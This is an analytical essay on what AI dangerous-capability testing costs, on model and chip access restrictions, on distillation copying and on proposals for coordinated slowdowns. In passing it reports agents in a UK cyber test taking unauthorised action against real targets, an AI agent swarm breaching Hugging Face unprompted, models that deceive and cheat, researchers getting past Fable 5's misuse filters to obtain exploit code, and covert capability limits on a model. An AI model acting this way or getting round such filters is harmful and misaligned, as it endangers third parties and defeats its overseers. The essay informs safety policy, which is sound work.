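Somebody also has to build the tasks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes volunteers who spend five weeks just adapting published benchmarks to a common software library. New tasks can cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments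 for these flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Checking tasks for mistakes is much cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an AI system can look for them at about 60 cents a task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. In one example of such mistakes, Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in a benchmark's original version.

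To interpret a score, testers often need a human baseline, which shows how well skilled people do on the same tasks. METR collected 71 expert attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Each attempt lasted up to eight hours, so the baseline took as much as 568 hours of expert work.

Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described changes to its security and the remaining work.

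### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers can cut most of the questions from a test, because a small share of them often accounts for most of the difference between models. One method cut a general knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. On another large collection of tests, researchers used 100 to 200 times less computing power and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

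According to Hugging Face, the best method for shortening tests of agents cuts the cost by only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each task takes many steps, and its result varies between attempts, so even a short list of tasks is expensive. No general method exists for shortening tests in which an agent must train a model.

The method for testing agents keeps only tasks that agents completed in 30 to 70 percent of past attempts. This works for ranking models but is a poor way to look for danger, because it discards the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, and a dangerous new ability would probably show up first on those tasks.

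Falling prices give limited help to safety testers, who usually need to test the best available model, because that model has become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on several benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and used more tokens. At the low end of both ranges, a test that costs $10,000 today would, a year later, cost $2,000 with an equally capable model and $30,000 with the new best model.

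### Cheap tests can miss dangerous abilities

Testers can save money by stopping each attempt early, but they may then underestimate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tracked how agents' results changed as they were allowed to use more tokens. For about 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens. For the newest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Time horizon here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

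Agents use tokens to carry out each step, check the result and recover from mistakes, so longer tasks require more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and can use billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could do it.

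At the prices listed in *Automated Benchmark Auditing* for Claude Opus 4.7, reading 50 million tokens costs $250, or $25 if the model is rereading stored text. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but a tester has to pay it for every run, with dozens of tasks and each task run several times on several models.

Even AISI economises by running more expensive tests fewer times. On The Last Ones, it ran some models an average of 15 times with up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times with up to 100 million. If a model can complete an attack one time in ten, testers have a 21 percent chance of missing this ability with 15 runs and a 59 percent chance with 5.

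Larger budgets do not always improve scores. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The gains seem to be largest where agents can check their own work, as in programming and hacking. AISI is trying to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones, and it has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. Until such predictions are reliable, a low score from a small budget is weak evidence that a model is safe.

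### An expensive network and a cheap attack

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000.

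AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If five specialists had worked on it full-time at $15,000 a month each, their labour would have cost $375,000, almost 190 times as much as the 12 runs. These staffing and pay figures are illustrative, but half as many people would still have cost far more than the runs.

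Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer". Once every new model can break in, the test no longer shows how much more capable the next one is, so the institute has to build a harder one. Better models can therefore raise the cost of keeping a test useful, even when they make it cheaper to run.

### The price of a modest programme

The table shows the estimated cost of a modest set of tests for one new model. The prices for models, scoring and software flaws come from the figures above, while the pay rates and the size of the programme are assumptions.

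| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight times each | One ninth of $40,000, times 8 | $36,000 |
| PaperBench, three times | $9,500 each, including grading and computers | $28,500 |
| Twelve runs on an existing network range | $168 each | $2,000 |
| Human baseline | 568 hours at $100 | $57,000 |
| Two unpublished software flaws | $75,000 each | $150,000 |
| Three specialists for three months | $15,000 a month each | $135,000 |
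| Total | | $408,500 |

Running and grading the model accounts for only 16 percent of the total cost. The programme leaves out secure facilities, building a new range and any laboratory study of biological risks, so a thorough programme would cost much more.

In 2024 AISI offered researchers grants of up to £200,000, or about $268,000 at the exchange rate of late 2026. The closest comparison for an evaluator is the price of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and an audit with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year.

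Governments have more to spend. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November.

| Budget | Amount | Share needed for the programme |
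|---|---|---|
| Largest AISI research grant in 2024 | $268,000 | 152% |
| Fee for a deeper audit | $1 million | 41% |
| Additional funding for AISI | $161 million | 0.25% |
| Anthropic's revenue in one quarter | $17 billion | 0.0024% |

The programme would cost one and a half times the research grant. Anthropic takes in enough revenue to cover that cost in a little over three minutes.

### For the largest developers, delay costs more

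Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $5.2 billion in those four weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by 5 percent, a four-week delay would cost about $260 million in sales, more than 600 times the price of the test programme.

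This calculation probably overstates the loss. Some customers would buy later, and revenue is not profit (Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter). Testing also adds little or no delay if evaluators can work while engineers finish preparing a release. But even a tenth of the estimated loss would be over 60 times the cost of the tests. Delay could also cost more than a more ambitious testing programme. Alexander guessed that testing under the 2025 American bills would cost a large developer $25 million. A four-week delay would cost more than that in sales if the new model raised revenue by half a percent.

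Grants for testing would therefore do little to change how long the largest developers test. Faster tests or a waiting period for every developer would help more.

Longer outside tests create other problems for developers. Charnock and colleagues note that staff have to supervise the evaluators and protect company secrets. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluators test a different version from the one the company releases.

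### Who else can pay

Everyone else faces some combination of high prices, poor access and too few experts. This puts a full testing programme out of their reach, but they can still run some tests. Several agent benchmarks each cost less than $10 to run on a cheap model.

Most start-ups build products on other companies' models. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats a second-hand estimate that testing can take 10 to 15 percent of what an organisation spends on running models. That is a real burden, but it would seldom put a company out of business. For start-ups that train their own small models, testing may cost more than training. To test one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, researchers have to train it 80 times for 12 hours each. This takes about $2,400 of computer time, which most companies could afford. The modest programme above would be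 much harder to afford, since it would take almost 14 percent of the money of a start-up that had raised $3 million.

Publishers of open-weight models can leave much of the testing to others. For example, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. But a publisher cannot recall a model if a test after release finds something dangerous. Testing an open-weight model properly before release is also harder than testing a closed one, because users can retrain it. A careful publisher therefore has to test both the model and the versions that others could make by retraining it. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though retraining might undo it.

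Academics can still afford tests made up of lists of questions, but agent tests are harder to afford. Hugging Face points out that a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs over $150,000. Abbas and colleagues describe volunteers who, when they can't afford to run a whole benchmark, check their version of it on a random sample costing at most $100, or on 10 to 20 percent of the data. Abbas and colleagues warn that this can miss rare but important cases, and safety testers are often looking for those cases.

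Evaluators with enough money may still lack access. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on usage. Running 78 cyber tasks five times each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could take 19.5 billion tokens. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Finishing the tasks in a week would require 116 million tokens an hour, day and night, while four weeks would reduce that to 29 million. A larger budget does not help if the cap is below the required rate.

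Most outside evaluators also get only black-box access: they can prompt a model and read its outputs but cannot examine its internal workings. Deeper access would let them retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internals for signs of deception. Developers worry that this access would make their methods easier to steal. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see.

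Small states are short of experts as well as money. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. A country without such a team can use British results, and AISI has agreements to work with Australia and Germany, among others. But those results may not cover the country's own languages or infrastructure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that people from the Global South are underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

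### Does mandatory testing protect the incumbents?

Critics of mandatory testing say it favours companies that are already rich. The figures support this up to a point. A $1 million audit would take 10 percent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only about 0.0015 percent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Delay may also be harder on a newcomer, because a large developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up with no other product may run out of money.

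However, testing is a small part of what a new frontier developer must spend. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, and Alexander's figure for the next generation is far higher. A $1 million audit would add at most 2 percent to the cost of training. The objection is therefore weak against rules that cover only frontier developers, but much stronger against rules that cover everyone who trains or adapts a model.

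The usual remedy is a threshold that exempts small companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its basic audit only for frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, a deeper audit for the most advanced systems. But a small company can build on a powerful open-weight model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover this case better than one based on company size, but someone would have to pay to test whether a model exceeds it.

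Public funding could pay for that first test. The additional money for AISI would cover almost 400 programmes like the one above, although the institute also has to pay for its research and new tests. Public bodies may also come to rely on the companies. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Donated access like this would be a problem for an institute that judges the donors' models, because the companies could threaten to withdraw it.

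Sharing results would also save money. Hugging Face says that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, and publish only a single score that nobody else can build on. It recommends publishing full records in a common format, so that the next group can spend its money on new questions. This would help academics and small states most. But detailed records of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and developers could train their models on published tasks, so the most sensitive tests would have to stay private. Abbas and colleagues add that if everyone relies on one collection of tests, its mistakes will affect everyone's results.

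Guaranteed access would help evaluators more than any of these remedies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, and that some have called for a legal safe harbour to protect them. A safe harbour would cost governments little, as would guaranteeing evaluators 20 business days with each new model. But the guarantee would delay releases, so each developer has a reason to resist it unless its rivals have to wait as well.

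## Restricting access to models and chips

A developer can give a new model to a few trusted users while it works on safeguards for a wider release. Governments can deny rivals the chips they need to build a similar model, and companies can try to stop rivals from copying their models. These measures can reduce misuse or protect a lead, but whether they slow the race depends on what the leader does with the extra time and how close its nearest rival is.

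### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organisations that defend or run critical software. In the model's safety document, Anthropic said it restricted access because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary because it gave the software industry time to prepare.

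The restriction ended 63 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new filters. The filters are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed. Anthropic says it deliberately made the filters too strict so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". This avoided a longer wait, but it meant that more of customers' requests were blocked than necessary.

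OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available on about 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both far ahead of the previous trend, in which the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. AISI's test set had six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

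A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear about 37 percent of the time. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, so it was probably somewhat stronger than GPT-5.5.

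The public could therefore use a roughly comparable model from a competitor for more than six of the nine weeks. Anthropic's restraint did not hold OpenAI back, nor did it provoke OpenAI into building that model, since nobody can train a frontier model in 16 days.

Anthropic delayed the public release, but its own development doesn't seem to have slowed. The newer version of Mythos Preview was clearly better than the one AISI had first tested, and by June Anthropic had a successor that was at least as capable in most cases and cost less than half as much to use.

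### Sorting the users

OpenAI handled the danger from GPT-5.5 by dividing its users into three tiers. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Security workers who prove their identity and purpose can join Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes the filters for defensive work. In May, a smaller group received a third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for jobs such as breaking into a client's systems with permission.

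In OpenAI's example of the difference, a user asks for working code to exploit a flaw that is already public. The standard model refuses, and the trusted-access version writes the code. If the user then asks the trusted-access version to try the attack on a live website, it also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber does so. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

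Vetted access lets a company earn money from a dangerous ability without offering it to everyone, so caution costs the company less. This makes vetted access easier to maintain during a race than a complete ban on release, but it also means that vetted access puts very little pressure on anyone to develop more slowly.

The restrictions depend on filters, which can fail. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no general way around Fable 5's filters in over 1,000 hours, but Anthropic reported that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company thinks ruling out such methods is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

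### Nineteen days under a government order

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its customers' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls.

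The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's filters. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

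Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order followed no transparent legal process. It also argues that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in opposing the order, but the order did bind only one developer while its competitors kept selling models that could do the same thing. It could have slowed Anthropic's research by taking the best models away from foreign staff, but like any restraint on a single competitor, it gave the others, including OpenAI and Google, no reason to slow theirs.

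### A hold with no end date

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed another restriction. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei said the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse filters were not good enough for them. The pause will last until Anthropic decides that the filters have improved. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a separate delay to training from the same essay.

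It is too early to know whether competitors will take advantage of Anthropic's hold on its next model. Investors were not alarmed by the announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market next opened. But the essay announcing the hold contained so much else that the rise shows little about how much the hold will hurt Anthropic.

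The Mythos restriction suggests that holding back a release gives defenders and filter designers more time but doesn't stop a company from improving the model. Outsiders can't judge whether the restriction slows anything else without knowing what Anthropic's engineers are doing in the meantime.

### Four years of chip rules

Export controls on chips act earlier, by limiting how many models a rival can train and how many customers it can serve. American policy on these chips, most of which Nvidia designs, has changed direction several times.

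| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The United States bans sales to China of the H100, then a leading Nvidia chip |
| April 2025 | It also halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the export limits |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 if the government gets 25 percent |
| January 2026 | A new rule replaces a presumption against H200 licences with case-by-case review |
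| August 2026 | The first H200s reach ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | New rules stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and Nvidia ends H200 sales in China |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) describes the reversal over the H20, and the law firm Pillsbury describes the December announcement. The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20, since it is roughly six times as powerful according to Tom's Hardware. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports the change in how officials review licences.

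Members of Congress objected to the rule allowing H200 sales. Representative Gregory Meeks called the policy a strategic mistake, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). He noted that the Justice Department had just broken up a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

In practice, hardly any H200s went to China. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that Beijing told its customs officers to block them and warned technology companies to buy them only if necessary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, but he told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US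 says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

When deliveries finally began, each of the two buyers had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thought the deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

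Nvidia's H200 sales in China lasted about three months. On 16 November the US government issued new rules, and the next day Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the chips there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia still had permission to sell them, as the title of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) states. The new rules closed a large gap. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

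### Do chip controls buy time?

Supporters say that controls preserve a lead that would let the United States slow down for safety without falling behind. In the projection Alexander cites, direct sales of advanced chips would cut America's advantage over China in new computing power from about tenfold to twofold. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, a tenfold advantage would make American research 3.2 times as fast as China's, while a twofold advantage would make it 1.4 times as fast. The real relationship could be quite different, but chips matter a great deal under any plausible version of it.

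In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants democracies to slow down at home while "holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and, without having read them in full, supports the three chip bills Amodei backs. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the country.

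Critics reply that controls push China to make its own chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* adds that the controls still leave open many routes, including licensed chips, other countries' computers and open-source technology. China's reluctance to buy H200s partly supports the critics, since it shows that the government will accept weaker chips now to avoid depending on America later. But it also suggests that China would have kept building its own industry even if the controls had been lifted. After the reversals of 2025, Chinese buyers could not sensibly count on Nvidia, whatever the current rule was. U.S. policy may have encouraged China to replace American chips almost as much as strict controls would have, while delaying its progress less.

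Controls might also worsen the rivalry by convincing Chinese leaders that America wants to hold their country back. This is plausible, but Chinese investment in AI chips is weak evidence for it, because the investment would look much the same if its only purpose were to make money or reduce dependence.

The bigger problem with the argument about buying time is that the American lead over China does not give any one company time to slow down. Even if chip controls kept China a year behind, Anthropic could not have spent that year on testing without falling behind OpenAI, which trailed it by 16 days in April. A government could use a national lead to slow all its companies together, but without a common rule, the companies will probably use it up racing one another.

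### How far behind is China?

These estimates of the gap do not form a trend because they measure different things. The four months between o1 and R1 and the narrowing that Abiri reports both concern models that are now well out of date. Alexander's estimate of one to two years refers to a lead in computing power, which affects future models more than present ones.

A more recent case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Fable 5. Moonshot claimed world-class results on several benchmarks, but companies choose which benchmarks to report, so the real gap could be much longer than 37 days. How Moonshot caught up is also disputed.

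### Copying by asking questions

A company distils a stronger model by sending it many prompts and training its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. The company still needs chips and a decent model to start from, but it avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions. According to CyberScoop, the companies spread their requests across many accounts and platforms. The Associated Press (2026)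 quotes the agencies as saying this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Price is no obstacle to copying on this scale. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, at most 1 percent of Hugging Face's estimate of the cost of training a frontier model. The requests are also hard to detect. In the copying that Anthropic complained of earlier, the fraudulent accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which could pass for ordinary work.

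In July, after the first accusations about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry responded to the September advisory a day after it came out, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The Associated Press described that reply as hitting back.

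The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The legal distinction between the two is unclear. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law has a usable definition of distillation.

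### How much does copying explain?

American officials give distillation the most weight. CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider it a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, and an unnamed official told Reuters in November that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, similarly calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

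The case of Kimi K3 supports the more modest view. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained the model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, according to Caixin Global. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, because the American order had taken it offline for most of June. Moonshot must have done most of the training before Fable 5 was available. Either a few days of answers from a better model can greatly improve a nearly finished one, or Fable 5 contributed little. If the first explanation is right, a leader loses part of its advantage almost as soon as it opens a model to the public, even with a filter meant to stop copying.

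The advisory alleges that DeepSeek used distillation to produce training data for R1 and made false claims about its computing power. If so, R1 depended partly on computing that OpenAI had already paid for. That would make R1 poor evidence that a clever company can match American models with very little computing power, or that export controls have failed, though many people took it as evidence of both.

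Kratsios also doubts that abilities gained through distillation will last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If copying is the main reason China has kept up, the gap should widen when American companies close the accounts used for copying or keep their best models private. If Chinese developers keep catching up at the same rate, the officials have overestimated the role of copying.

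### What open-weight followers do to a lead

The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user's access to it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The filters on Fable 5 therefore protect the public only until an open-weight model has the same capabilities.

AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, counting from April 2026, a freely available model would have matched Mythos Preview at hacking between August and November. This projection rests on only two models, so the true date could fall well outside that range. Anthropic's restriction was still useful because it gave defenders two months to find and fix flaws before the general release. It would perhaps have taken four to seven months before anyone could attack with a similar model that had no filters.

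Fast followers also increase the share of a company's lead that each month of caution uses up. A company with a four-month lead can spend one month on extra tests and keep three quarters of that lead. If copying and open publication cut the lead to two months, the same tests use up half. Followers can also offer a similar model cheaply, which reduces the revenue that pays for the leader's next one.

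Letting competitors catch up quickly has a benefit, because a short-lived lead is less valuable and gives a company less reason to hurry. But a company that believes automated research will soon give it a permanent lead may speed up if a competitor is close behind.

### What rivals cannot see

Keeping a model private is the surest protection against copying, and it keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals. But rivals then know less about what the company has. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it and 105 days before the public could use a model of that class. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress suggests that such gaps make a shared promise to slow down harder to keep.

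A company can reduce this problem by publishing what a model can do without letting people use it. From 7 April, anyone could read Anthropic's safety tests of Mythos Preview, and AISI later published its own. Rivals then knew roughly how their own models compared, without using Mythos Preview. But the information soon goes out of date. AISI's first report understated what the model could do a few weeks later, because Anthropic had continued to improve it. Publishing results can also spur rivals on, as the release of o1 did.

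A developer's own researchers have the fullest access and can use a private model to build its successor. Anthropic at first secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help outsiders with AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company gave up the secrecy within a day or so of the release, after accusations of "secret sabotage". According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user. Such a limit may slow competitors and independent safety researchers, but it leaves the leader free to speed up.

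Restricting the access of a developer's own staff to a model is more likely to slow development. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Rivals cannot verify the delay or tell how much research the model did in the meantime.

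## Audits, laws and voluntary slowdowns

A company that privately delays a model gives its rivals no reason to wait as well. To address this problem, employees of the frontier developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They made the request in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

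### What the employees asked for

The statement drew 1,386 signatures. Of the 1,134 signers on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers may have had the political climate in mind.

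John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This could matter in the earlier game where second place was worth 70 points, because a developer's best choice there depends on what it expects its rival to do. Learning that the rival's senior researchers would like to go slower might change that choice. But the signers gave up very little by signing, few of them decide how fast their companies move, and almost half of the early signers worked for one company.

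After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said society might need time to "harden" against each new level of capability.

### Amodei's plan and its supporters

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

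He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's model of the race depends on the same assumption.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third step, democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

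By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed the idea of slowing down (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had come out against it two days earlier. The support was encouraging, but a chief executive can sincerely offer to slow down if everyone else does and still go at full speed until they do.

### Vetting models before release

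The American government had already begun to delay particular models. After the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June, officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because they thought its capabilities were similar to Fable 5's. Fortune described these decisions as made with few rules and little transparency.

An executive order from early June was meant to lead to a more regular process. At the start of August, officials met the leading companies at the White House to review a voluntary framework for testing new models. Companies may submit an advanced model for government tests up to 30 days before its public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The capability threshold for testing is classified. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that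 smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

Secrecy may stop hostile governments from learning what worries American officials. But it makes the framework less useful as a common rule, because a company cannot plan for a threshold it does not know, or tell whether its competitors had to meet the same one.

Companies have a reason to use the voluntary framework. The government had just shown that it could remove a model from the market, and a month of tests may be less disruptive than a sudden withdrawal. The tests delay public release, but a developer can keep using the model for its own research while officials examine it.

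### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as company controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

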